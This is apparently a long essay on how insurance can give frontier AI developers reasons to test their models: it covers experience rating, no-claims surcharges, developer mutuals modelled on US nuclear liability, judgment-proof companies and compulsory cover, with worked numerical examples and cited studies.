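Parra and Winter show that, in the simplest case, raising a developer's premiums for years after an accident does not make it test more. In their benchmark model, the insured party faces the same possible loss in each of two periods, care lowers the probability of that loss, and insurers compete. The insured can borrow and save at the same interest rate as the insurer, and the insurer can see how much the insured has saved. Two separate one-period contracts can then create any pattern of gains and losses that a two-period contract can.

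For the developer, a $50m surcharge spread over several years is equivalent to a $50m deductible paid in instalments. A developer that can borrow on the insurer's terms could take out a loan to pay the deductible at once, then repay it over the same period. Its incentive to test depends on the present value of what an accident costs it, which is the same in both cases.

Parra and Winter list four departures from this benchmark that make a long contract worth having:

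- The insurer can borrow more cheaply than the insured. A loss then raises later premiums, but only to spread its burden over time.
- Adverse selection exists from the start.
- The insurer can't see how much the insured saves, so it can't tell how the insured will respond to later terms.
- Care in one period continues to reduce risk in later periods, as maintenance does.

An AI developer's safety effort can have lasting effects, since a team that builds good testing tools for one model can use them on the next. In some economic models with lasting effort, the insurer needs to reward care only in the final period, because the prospect of a large reward at the end motivates the insured throughout. But insurers are almost always free to change their premiums every year, and long contracts are very rare. Long contracts also tend to attract buyers who know that they are high risks and expect their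 premiums to rise under yearly contracts.

Suppose the insurer can offer only one-year contracts and everyone knows the developer's underlying risk. Insurers then learn nothing new from an accident. A developer expected to test next year still has a 4% chance of an accident, and a competitor will sell it a policy with the usual $50m deductible for $2m, so an insurer that adds a surcharge loses the customer. In any model of this kind with a fixed number of years, each year's contract is the same as it would be in a one-year model.

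### When a loss damages the developer's reputation

The result changes if nobody yet knows how risky the developer is. A loss then makes insurers think the developer is riskier, and the fear of higher premiums gives it a reason to test. Parra and Winter show this with a two-year model based on Bengt Holmström's research on careers, in which employees work hard to convince future employers of their ability.

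In the model, the law requires full insurance, so there is no deductible to provide an incentive. The insured has an underlying safety level *θ*. Neither it nor the insurers know *θ*, only its distribution *F*, which has density *f*. The insured adds effort *a* at a cost *c(a)* and suffers a loss if *θ* + *a* falls below a fixed threshold *k*, so the probability of a loss is *F*(*k* − *a*). Premiums are fair, and the size of the loss is 1.

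In the second year the insured makes no effort, because no later premium depends on it. Insurers can't see the first year's effort, but they expect some level *a\**. They charge

- *F*(*k* − *a\**) in the first year;
- [*F*(*k*) − *F*(*k* − *a\**)] / [1 − *F*(*k* − *a\**)] in the second year, if the first passed without a loss;
- 1 in the second year, if there was a loss in the first.

A year without a loss rules out the least safe types, those with *θ* below *k* − *a\**. The remaining risk comes from types between *k* − *a\** and *k*, which avoided a loss only through effort. After a loss, insurers know that *θ* is below *k* − *a\**. Such a type will certainly have another loss once it stops making an effort, so its premium equals the whole loss.

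The insured increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected saving on the next premium:

*c*′(*a*) = *f*(*k* − *a*) × (premium after a loss − premium after a clean year).

In equilibrium, the insured chooses the effort that insurers expected. Parra and Winter assume that the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. The gap between the two premiums is always positive, so the insured always makes some effort in the first year, even with full cover.

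The worked example fits this model if *θ* is evenly spread between 0 and 1, *k* is 0.08, and testing raises *a* from 0 to 0.04. The developer's chance of a loss is then 8% without testing and 4% with it. With a $100m loss, the first premium is $4m. The second is about $4.2m after a clean year and $100m after an accident, so an accident costs the developer $95.8m in higher premiums. Testing cuts the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, which saves the developer an expected $3.8m, and it costs $2m. The developer tests in the first year and skips the test in the second.

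The $100m premium is so high because accidents in this model depend only on safety and effort. Parra and Winter make this assumption to keep the algebra simple, and note that adding luck would smooth the result. Luck can also make the incentive much smaller. Suppose half of all developers have a 2% chance of an accident and half have 6%, and nobody knows which are which. One accident raises a developer's estimated risk to 5%, compared with just under 4% after a clean year, so the fair premium differs by only about $1m. Even if that difference never faded, it would take nearly 50 years to add up to the $50m that the developer needs, and a short loss record would do little to widen it.

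Where one loss does reveal a lot, the incentive to take care could be stronger than with no insurance. Parra and Winter conjecture that over many years the insured may make more effort than is efficient, because each year without a loss lowers every later premium. This may answer the objection that deductibles can only restore care to its uninsured level.

But reputation also exposes the developer to a risk it might want to insure against, that of turning out to be a high-risk customer. Palfrey and Spatt (1985), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Learning*, study a market in which insurer and customer both learn the customer's risk over time. Under the best long-term contract, customers who turn out to be low risks subsidise the others, the reverse of ordinary experience rating. Raising a developer's premium when its reputation worsens removes this protection.

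Bourlès's *Prevention incentives in long-term insurance contracts* examines the same conflict when early effort changes the insured's later risk. In the second period, everyone learns whether the insured is a high or a low risk, as they might from a medical check-up. If the insurer could observe effort, both types would pay the same second premium. When effort is hidden, the high-risk type must pay more. The difference in utility between the two premiums, which is the incentive gap applied at the next renewal, must be at least the cost of effort divided by the fall in the chance of becoming high-risk. If a $2m safety programme made a risk-neutral developer ten percentage points less likely to receive a high-risk rating, the two premiums would have to differ by at least $20m.

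### Discounts that last for ever

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, are much more optimistic about no-claims discounts. In their model, an insurer offers full cover every year at one of two premiums. Before each renewal, the insurer compares the customer's average past claim with the average that proper care would produce. If the customer's average is no higher than that benchmark plus a margin of error, the customer pays the low premium. Otherwise the customer pays a premium so high that going uninsured would be better. The low premium returns as soon as the customer's average is back within the margin.

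The margin has to shrink over time, but not too fast. Without any margin, bad luck would lead to penalties again and again even for a careful customer. With a fixed margin, the customer could be slightly careless for ever without paying for it. Rubinstein and Yaari use a theorem about how far averages stray from their expected value, the law of the iterated logarithm, to find a rate that avoids both errors. After *t* contracts, a sufficient margin is

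√(2*λσ*² log log *t* / *t*),

where *σ*² is the variance of yearly claims under proper care and *λ* is any number above 1. A careful customer then pays the penalty only a limited number of times, and a careless one gains nothing in the long run. Proper care is therefore the customer's best response, and the losses from hidden action disappear completely.

This conclusion conflicts with the earlier result that repetition adds nothing, even though both assume that the insurer knows the underlying risk. The difference lies mostly in what the insurer can commit to and where else the customer can go:

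| | Known risk, yearly contracts | Unknown risk, yearly contracts | Rubinstein and Yaari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the relationship | Any fixed number of years | Two years | Endless |
| Rival insurers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurer must follow a rule announced at the start | No | No | Yes |
| What the customer cares about | Each year's result | Each year's result | Only the long-run average |
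| Effect of repetition on care | None | Some care in the first year | Proper care every year |

AI developers meet almost none of Rubinstein and Yaari's conditions. A developer can approach other insurers and may not survive for decades, and its investors care about this year's results. The rule would also need a very long record to work for large, rare losses. In the worked example, claims average $4m a year with careful testing and $8m without it. With one contract a year, the rule's margin over the careful average would stay above $4m for about 70 years. Until then, a developer that never tested could average $8m a year in claims and still pay the low premium.

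### How a surcharge loses its force

A surcharge works only if the developer expects to pay it. Suppose the developer sees a 40% chance of escaping a $50m surcharge by moving to an insurer that doesn't charge for the accident. The expected surcharge is then $30m, well short of the $50m needed to make the test worthwhile, so the developer skips the test.

The insurer could raise the surcharge to about $83m, so that a 60% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $50m. It could also keep the original surcharge and add a $20m deductible, since the developer can't escape a deductible by changing insurers. If the chance of escape were above 50%, no surcharge would be enough by itself, because it would have to exceed the $100m loss.

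Evidence from small employers suggests that competing insurers don't impose meaningful surcharges unless the law requires them to. Neuhauser (2012) compared what US employers paid for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, with the premiums their underlying risk would justify. One $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised the premium by about 16% where an official experience-rating scheme applied, but by only about 0.5% where none did. In California, every insurer must use the same experience-rating plan, so employers can't escape their record by changing insurers. A similar rule for AI would need a shared record of developers' losses.

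Delay also weakens a surcharge. The California plan normally bases each year's rate on three earlier policy years, the last ending a year before the new policy begins. A loss in 2026 would therefore affect premiums in 2028, 2029 and 2030. If a developer paid a $50m surcharge in equal parts over those years and discounted future money at 10% a year, the surcharge would be worth only about $38m in 2026, too little to make the test worth its cost. A manager who expects to leave before 2028 might ignore the surcharge.

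Claims can also arrive years after the harm. A victim may not know at first that a model caused the damage, or may take years to sue. If half of all claims arrive after the insurer has returned the rebate, a $50m rebate creates a gap of only $25m. The insurer can hold the money longer, but at 5% interest each extra year costs the developer $2.5m unless the insurer pays that interest. Retrospective rating avoids this cost because the insurer can recalculate the premium whenever a new claim comes in. But the insurer must then collect the extra premium years later, from a company that may have changed greatly.

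The developer can also keep a claim off its record. Robinson and Zheng (2010), in *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts*, point out that experience rating gives drivers a reason both to avoid accidents and to hide them. An AI developer facing a $50m surcharge would gain by quietly settling any claim it could settle for less than that. It would still pay for the accident itself, so it might still have an incentive to prevent small accidents. But the insurer would lose early warnings that could help it spot a dangerous developer before a large loss.

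### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

Workers' compensation provides the best evidence on experience rating, because many employers' premiums have depended on their own claims for years. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found "moderate evidence" that it improves safety. Six studies linked the introduction of experience rating to fewer injuries, and seven linked stronger experience rating to fewer and less severe injuries. It is hard to tell how much these results reflect safer workplaces, because employers can also improve their records by discouraging claims.

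Zhang, Li and colleagues studied more than a decade of California records for the state's workers' compensation rating bureau in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023). They compared employers that had just become subject to experience rating with unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. In the first year, the newly rated employers' claims per dollar of payroll fell by 17% more than the others', and the effect lasted for the three years studied. The researchers also followed employers whose rating went from better than average to worse than average. By the third year, these employers' claims had fallen by 8% more than those of other rated employers.

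The second comparison must account for luck. An employer's rating gets worse after an unusually bad year, and its next year will probably be better even if it does nothing. In the California data, claims at these employers fell from about 200 per $100m of payroll in the bad year to 121 the next year, before the higher premium took effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore used that next year as the baseline for measuring the premium's effect. An AI insurer would overstate the effect of its surcharge if it credited the surcharge with every improvement after an accident.

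Their study counts claims, so it can't distinguish injuries that employers prevented from injuries that went unreported. Neuhauser, however, estimates that extending experience rating to more small employers would cut injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and he attributes the reduction to better safety rather than less reporting.

Evidence from Ontario is less encouraging. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 firms under the province's retrospective scheme from 1998 to 2007. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, claims shifted from injuries that kept people off work to injuries that did not, with no significant change in the total. Tompa told the magazine that this suggested less severe injuries and less time off work.

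Employers may instead have brought injured people back sooner. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes related research by Tompa that supports this explanation. Ontario firms with more money at stake had more denied claims, and more permanent impairment claims in which the worker had supposedly lost no time from work. They also had more claims that reopened after the firm was no longer financially responsible for them. Milder injuries would not easily explain this pattern. The reopened claims in particular suggest that an AI insurer should not pay a rebate too soon.

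The timing of the adjustment also matters. The same article compares 13,000 organisations in Ontario, which received rebates and surcharges at the end of each year, with 6,600 in British Columbia, where premiums changed gradually in response to several years of claims. Over five years, claims fell faster and further in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. Tompa suggests that a gradual scheme gives organisations less reason to suppress costs for a year, but may also discourage expensive safety improvements that don't pay off quickly. For an AI developer, thorough pre-deployment testing is one such expense, because under a gradual scheme one year without claims would lower its premium only slightly.

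Injured workers file their own claims, yet the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* reports that a British Columbia study found under-claiming to be common. An AI developer may be able to hide small incidents even more easily than an employer can, because it often holds the only complete logs of what its model did and can offer an unhappy customer a refund in return for silence. It would struggle to hide a $100m loss, but it may go years without one. A premium based on reported claims would then depend mostly on small incidents, which are the easiest to hide.

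## Pools in which developers share one another's losses

Other developers are better placed than an outside insurer to judge a developer's safety work. Their engineers run similar tests and could probably tell a thorough red-team report from a thin one. If several developers insured one another, each would also have money at stake in the others' testing.

A *mutual* is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Members elect the board and pay premiums in advance, and the mutual returns money it doesn't need as a dividend. If claims exceed its funds, it may make a *call*, which requires every member to pay more. Dividends and calls are premium-sharing rules, but they depend on the whole pool's losses rather than on one member's record.

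Suppose five developers like the one in the worked example form a mutual, each with a possible $100m loss. Each pays in $25m, so the mutual holds $125m. After a year without accidents, every member gets its $25m back. If there is one accident, each gets back $5m. Two accidents cost $200m, so the mutual calls for another $15m from each member. If accidents are independent, the chance of two or more in a year is about 1.5% when every member tests and 5.4% when none does.

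### Why each member prefers to leave testing to the others

An accident costs each of the five developers in this pool $20m, including the one that caused it. Thorough testing costs a developer $2m and makes an accident four percentage points less likely, which saves that developer $0.8m on average and the other four a total of $3.2m. This is a *free-rider problem* because each member gains from the others' precautions whether or not it takes any itself.

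| What the developer does | What the other four do | Its expected share of losses | Its test | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Test | $4.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Skips the test | Test | $4.8m | – | $4.8m |
| Tests | Skip the test | $7.2m | $2.0m | $9.2m |
| Skips the test | Skip the test | $8.0m | – | $8.0m |

The developer saves $1.2m by skipping the test, whatever the others do. If all five skip it, each pays $8m instead of $6m. Owning the insurer doesn't change this incentive, because an accident reduces every member's dividend by the same amount.

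A deductible can solve the problem. Suppose each member pays the first *D* of its own loss *L* before the pool's *n* members split the rest. Its own accident then costs it *D* + (*L* − *D*)/*n*. For testing to pay, this must be at least the incentive gap *G*, so

*D* ≥ (*nG* − *L*) / (*n* − 1).

With five members, a $100m loss and a $50m gap, the deductible must be at least $37.5m. The developer then bears $37.5m plus a fifth of the remaining $62.5m, for a total of $50m. A pool of two needs no deductible because each member already bears half of its own loss. A pool of ten would need a deductible of about $44m, and in a very large pool the deductible would approach the $50m that an outside insurer would require.

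The risk-averse developer from the earlier example needs a deductible of only about $27m in the five-member pool. Its total cost is $6.5m, compared with $8.6m uninsured and $6.4m with an outside insurer that charges a fair premium. The mutual costs slightly more than the outside insurer because the developer also bears part of the losses from other members' accidents. But if the outside insurer added more than about 7% to its premium for costs and profit, a mutual that cost nothing to run would be cheaper.

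### What members can do about a careless colleague

When one member skips the test, the other four together lose $3.2m on average, so they would gain by spending anything less than that to make it run the test. But each would rather the others paid for the inspection, which is a reason for the mutual to employ inspectors and charge all members for them.

Inspections need to be backed by a penalty. Without a deductible, a member gains $1.2m by skipping the test. If inspectors detect a skipped test half the time, a $2.4m penalty removes that gain, but if they detect it only one time in ten, the penalty must be $12m. Expulsion could cost a developer far more than either penalty if its customers insist on cover. The calculation depends on whether inspectors can recognise superficial testing, and outside insurers that offer discounts for tests face the same problem.

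Members may also share a reputation. A serious accident at one developer could drive customers away from the others or bring stricter regulation for all of them, so they have some reason to police one another even without a pool.

Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals tend to have less moral hazard and prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. He attributes this to peer pressure, better information and the fact that policyholders keep the savings from preventing losses. But companies willing to accept inspection by their peers may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

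### Nuclear liability in layers

The US nuclear industry combines shared losses with inspection, and both Trout's proposal and its critics look to it for evidence. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must arrange money to compensate the public after an accident, and the Act limits how much they owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the amounts for 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

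| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers, in return for annual premiums | $500m per site |
| Second layer | All operators, after an accident | Up to about $158m per reactor, or about $15bn from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers | All operators | Up to about $7.9m more per reactor |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

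American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association founded in 1956, sells the first layer. Its owners are insurance companies rather than nuclear operators.

In the second layer, the operators insure one another. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls it a "self-insurance system" in which every reactor of at least 100 megawatts owes an equal share. Operators pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society. A standard policy form in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limits the payout to the premiums collected, plus any contingent liability of the insurers. The full $15bn is therefore available only if operators can pay when their premiums are due.

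Suppose an accident causes $1.5bn of damage. The first layer pays $500m, and the operators cover the rest by paying about $10.5m for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that caused the accident. A company with a single reactor therefore bears only about 1% of any loss in the second layer, compared with 20% for each member of the five-developer pool. This liability alone gives the company very little reason to be careful, though the possible loss of its own plant gives it a much stronger one.

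The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to about $71m in claims and legal costs. The first layer of insurance then covered up to $140m, so the other operators owed nothing. Trout recounts that the public and regulatory backlash still hurt them by damaging the industry's profits and slowing its expansion.

### Inspectors after Three Mile Island

After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, shares good practice and sends operators report cards. The industry also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL insures operators' own property, including the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, whereas ANI insures their liability to the public.

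The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of onsite property cover for each reactor site, a rule it introduced after Three Mile Island. Only NEIL currently provides that cover. It insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. An operator therefore cannot easily meet the federal insurance requirement without accepting inspection by the industry's own institute.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has its own engineers inspect plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, these visits supplement the inspections by the NRC and INPO and supply information for underwriting and rating. They produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which ANI uses in setting each premium. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, so even a rating that halved it would save only about $550,000 a year, a small sum for a nuclear plant. The inspectors' recommendations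 may do more for safety than the discount does.

Trout describes the post-1979 system as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation that substantially raised safety. He relies largely on Joseph Rees's 1996 book about INPO and on research by John Gudgel. In one case, peer pressure on a plant owner was not enough, and INPO needed a regulator that could revoke a licence. It leaked damaging information about the owner to the NRC, and the leak led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

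The evidence cannot show how much of the improvement came from insurance. After the accident, federal rules changed, INPO began its inspections, NEIL began selling cover, and operators feared that another accident would ruin them all. These changes affected the whole industry, so there is no group of similar US reactors outside the system for comparison.

The accident also happened while ANI was insuring operators' liability. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals handle shared risks better than investor-owned insurers. But the comparison is weak because NEIL and ANI cover different losses. NEIL's members own the reactors that a serious accident would destroy, so they have a strong reason to prevent one whatever type of insurer they use. A mutual for AI developers would mostly cover harm to outsiders, which ANI covers in the nuclear industry.

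Shared reputation can also encourage members to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

### A mutual for frontier developers

In December 2025, Trout proposed a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably a mutual. His employer sells AI insurance and could benefit if demand for such cover grew, though he says it did not fund the research.

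The law would require each of the few frontier developers to buy at least about $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own captive insurer, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly through an association like ANI.

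Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, or $18m to $30m a year on a $300m policy. He expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500m. A mutual could charge less because it would return any surplus to its members, but it would still have to fund large claims. Without reinsurance, a $2bn claim would cost five equal members $400m each.

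Trout expects the mutual to invest in safety research that no developer would fund alone, because all the members would share the benefit. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as nuclear organisations do. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit from safety research than competing insurers, which might lose customers to rivals that had not paid for it. Trout cites studies consistent with this, including one of public monopolies in Swiss housing insurance, though houses are much easier to assess than frontier models.

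An important exception arises under a negligence rule, because courts often judge whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A mutual that insured every frontier developer could reduce its members' liability by keeping the industry's standards low. It would want each member to meet the usual standard of testing, but might resist raising that standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the industry's standards don't affect what a developer owes.

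Trout also hopes that members would restrain another member who sincerely misjudges a dangerous model. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking such a model is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23%. Members of a mutual vote for its board, so competing developers would gain some influence over one another's safety decisions. That influence would matter only if the mutual could learn of the danger and impose conditions before release.

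### Making competitors pay when a developer can't

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that a developer that causes a catastrophe should pay until its money runs out, and the other frontier developers should pay the rest. If the developer had $2bn and owed $10bn, four equal competitors would each owe $2bn of the remaining $8bn.

Friedman models the scheme on the US state funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurer fails. The developer's own wealth works like a very large deductible. In the worked example, a developer able to pay $100m would bear the whole loss and so would run the test. For any loss the developer can afford, the scheme therefore avoids the free-rider problem of the simple five-member pool.

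Friedman worries that this might destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, and considers making competitors pay before the company fails. The trigger would then have to be at least the incentive gap, $50m in the worked example, to preserve the developer's incentive. Competitors could instead lend the money, so that the developer bears more of the loss.

Each developer's share of the losses would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula that might use computing power, the number of a model's parameters (the numerical values adjusted in training) and revenue. These quantities are easy to measure but largely don't reflect testing, so a developer that doubled its red-teaming budget would owe the same share as before. Similarly, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the government based its fees for indemnifying nuclear plants on their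 maximum power output, so operators could not lower the fee by running a plant more carefully.

Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and perhaps form mutuals to cover their new liabilities. The nuclear operators shared liability before Three Mile Island but failed to organise effective inspection, which gives some reason to doubt Friedman's prediction. A mutual that collected premiums in advance would at least have money to pay inspectors before the first accident.

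### Five competitors instead of 95 reactors

Because there are few frontier developers, they can watch one another more easily, and each bears a larger share of its own losses. But their small number also limits how much they can raise together. Five developers paying the reactor maximum of $158m each would raise only $790m. To match the $15bn in the nuclear second layer, each would have to pay $3bn. A single flaw in several members' models could also produce claims against all of them at once. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, like Price-Anderson's, for losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

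Expulsion is a harsher punishment in such a small market. If the law required cover and only one mutual sold it, an expelled developer could not operate. Members could use this power to remove a rival or keep out a newcomer. They might instead be lenient, either because they feared the same treatment later or because the mutual would lose a fifth of its premiums. In 1979, most nuclear operators were regulated utilities with their own territories, so they had less to gain from one another's difficulties than AI developers do.

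Rivals can form a mutual. Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete for clients and can buy commercial cover. An AI mutual, however, would need to examine unreleased models, known weaknesses and release plans, all of which a competitor would value. An engineer on loan from a rival might understand them best but would take that knowledge back to the rival. Permanent staff bound by confidentiality would be safer, though the mutual would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

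Competition law limits what the members could agree on. A rule that every developer must test for the same dangerous ability has a plausible safety purpose, but an agreement to delay new releases could also protect the members' profits. In antitrust cases, US courts often apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive this test but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Unless its scope were limited, that exemption could also protect agreements that slow competitors down for commercial reasons.

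Differences between AI models may be harder to overcome. Most US power reactors have run for decades and belong to one of two basic types, so inspectors can learn from a fault at one plant what to look for at many others. AI developers may use different training methods and safeguards, and a new release can make last year's inspection out of date.

An equal split is also unfair when members' risks differ. If four members each have a 4% chance of a $100m accident and the fifth has a 2% chance, the fifth pays $3.6m on average for a risk that would cost it $2m on its own. It would have good reason to demand a lower premium or leave. To keep it, the mutual would have to estimate the risk of each member's latest model, which is the same problem an outside insurer faces.

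## When the developer cannot pay its share

Deductibles, surcharges and calls from a pool motivate a developer only if it has the money to pay them. So far, the developer in the worked example could afford the whole $100m loss. Suppose instead that it is a smaller company with $30m of assets and the same model. After an accident, its victims can recover at most $30m, because *limited liability* protects shareholders from paying the company's debts themselves. A party that can't pay all the damages it may owe is *judgment-proof*.

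Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, the small developer has only $30m to lose. Thorough testing makes an accident four percentage points less likely, which saves the developer $1.2m on average. Because the testing costs $2m, the developer skips it even without insurance.

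No coinsurance rate can change this. Testing is worth its cost to the developer only if an accident would leave it $50m worse off, and the developer has only $30m. A $50m surcharge fails for the same reason, and a $50m no-claims rebate would require the developer to have $52m in cash at the start of the year.

Judgment-proof companies also release too many products. Suppose the model would earn the small developer $5m. Even with testing, releasing it would cost society $6m ($2m for the test and $4m in expected harm), so the model should not be released. But the developer expects to lose only $2.4m (8% of $30m) if it releases the model untested, so it does, and the public faces $8m of expected harm.

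This simple model leaves out two effects that Trout discusses. First, victims can't claim money the developer has already spent on testing, which makes testing slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In the example this is worth only $80,000, and the figures below ignore it. The second effect, the loss of future profits, matters more. If bankruptcy would also cost the developer $20m in profits it expected to earn later, it would have $50m at stake and would run the test. The problem is therefore worst in companies with few assets and poor prospects.

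### How insurance can make this developer safer

Suppose the small developer buys full cover from an insurer that can verify the test. The premium is $4m if it tests and $8m if it doesn't. Testing now saves the developer $4m and costs $2m, so it tests.

Here, insurance leads the developer to take more care than it would uninsured. The insurer can pay the full $100m, so its premium reflects the whole loss rather than only the part the developer can afford. If the developer could pay the whole loss itself, a deductible could at best restore the care it would take without insurance.

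But the developer won't buy this policy voluntarily. It would pay $6m if it bought the policy and tested, but it expects to lose only $2.4m if it does neither. Of the $4m premium, $2.8m covers damages that the developer could not have paid itself. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral party whose assets are smaller than the possible loss never buys liability insurance at a fair premium.

A smaller policy is no more attractive. By a formula in Parra and Winter, roughly the first $73m of cover would benefit only the victims, because an accident would still leave the developer with nothing. Risk aversion would lead the company to insure only if it had enough assets to protect. With the risk aversion assumed earlier, a developer that could prove it had tested would choose full cover only if its assets exceeded about $70m. If its testing were hidden, the threshold would rise to about $75m, because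 the best available policy would leave it to bear part of the loss.

When losses vary in size, Parra and Winter find that a party protected by limited liability wants full cover for losses up to a certain size and none for larger ones, because bankruptcy would limit what it pays after a catastrophe. A low policy limit may therefore suit the developer as well as the insurer.

### The case for compulsory cover

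A law could make the developer buy $100m of cover before releasing its model. If the insurer can verify testing, the developer's cost rises by $3.6m, from $2.4m to $6m. The victims gain $5.6m, the average loss the developer would otherwise have left unpaid. The net benefit is $2m, because a $2m test prevents $4m of expected harm.

This benefit arises only if the insurer can observe something about the developer's care. If it can observe nothing, the developer pays $8m and skips the test, as it did under full cover in the original example. Compulsory cover then doesn't make any release safer, but it still ensures that victims get paid and stops a release that would earn only $5m.

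Compulsory cover could do harm if the developer is somewhat richer. With $60m of assets and no insurance, the developer tests because testing saves it $2.4m and costs $2m. If the law makes it buy full cover and the insurer can't see whether it tests, it stops testing, and the chance of an accident doubles.

Even partial cover can have this effect, because the premium uses up money that the developer would otherwise lose in an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls this "premium-related moral hazard". An uninsured developer with $51m would lose all of it in a $100m accident. It tests, because testing saves it $2.04m. If it must buy $50m of cover at a $2m premium, the same accident would still take everything it has left, but that is now only $49m. Testing then saves it only $1.96m, so it skips the test.

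Some governments once banned liability insurance because they feared it would weaken deterrence. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union did so, apparently for this reason. A ban would keep the $60m developer testing but would not get the $30m developer to test.

The insurer can make testing worthwhile for the developer without catching every skipped test. Suppose it charges the extra $4m only when it discovers a skipped test, and it discovers half of them. Skipping then adds $2m to the average premium, which is just enough to make the test worthwhile.

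Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they may cause. One of his sources, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, also finds that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. However, an insurer may find red-teaming much harder to judge than an oil or gas well, which regulators can inspect.

### Minimum assets, collateral and government money

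The law could instead require the developer to hold more assets, or the government could pay part of the loss. For the small developer in the example, the average results would be:

| Arrangement | Does it test? | Cost to the developer | Loss left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | No | $2.4m | $5.6m, victims |
| Compulsory full cover, testing verified | Yes | $6m | – |
| Compulsory full cover, testing hidden | No | $8m | – |
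| Minimum assets of $50m, owners add $20m | Yes | $4m | $2m, victims |
| Compulsory cover for 40% of the loss, testing verified; government pays the other 60% free | No | $3.2m | $4.8m, taxpayers |

A minimum asset requirement works even when nobody can see the testing, because the company's own money is at stake. Shavell finds that compulsory cover is better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either can be better when they can't. The main drawback of an asset requirement is that it excludes companies that can't raise the money. A developer with $30m might be able to borrow enough for a premium but not find another $20m of capital, even if its model is worth far more than the harm it could cause.

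Between the release and the accident, a company might also pay its assets out to shareholders, pledge them to lenders, or lose them in ordinary business. *Collateral* prevents this by setting the money aside with an insurer or trustee. But it strengthens the owners' incentive only if they stand to lose that money. If a bank lends the $20m and can recover nothing more from the developer after an accident, the bank bears that part of the loss, and the owners still have only $30m at stake. The bank would then need its own way of checking the developer's tests.

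A developer could avoid either requirement by releasing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets. Parra and Winter describe a New York case in which a taxi company split its cabs among separate, deliberately underfunded corporations. Courts can sometimes make a parent company or controlling shareholder pay. Shavell observes that extending liability this way reduces risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the company does.

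Governments often pay for large disasters without having promised to. Trout argues that no government can credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the disaster, and so do their insurers.

A formal *backstop*, in which the government covers losses above or alongside private insurance, can make the problem worse if it is free. In the last row of the table, the insurer covers only $40m of the loss, and the premium is $3.2m without testing and $1.6m with it. Testing therefore saves the developer $1.6m but costs $2m, so the developer loses money by testing even though the insurer can verify it perfectly. Charging for the government's share would restore the incentive, provided the charge also fell when the developer tested.

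After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had little time to design such a charge. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers limited terrorism cover or left the market after losing $32.5bn. Large construction projects stalled because bank loans often required the cover, and the government then provided subsidised insurance. If insurers suddenly withdrew from AI after a disaster, the government would probably face just as much pressure to provide cheap cover.

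To avoid this, Trout proposed in 2024 that developers of the largest models pay the government a fee for each training run. A survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if most others do too. To stop developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

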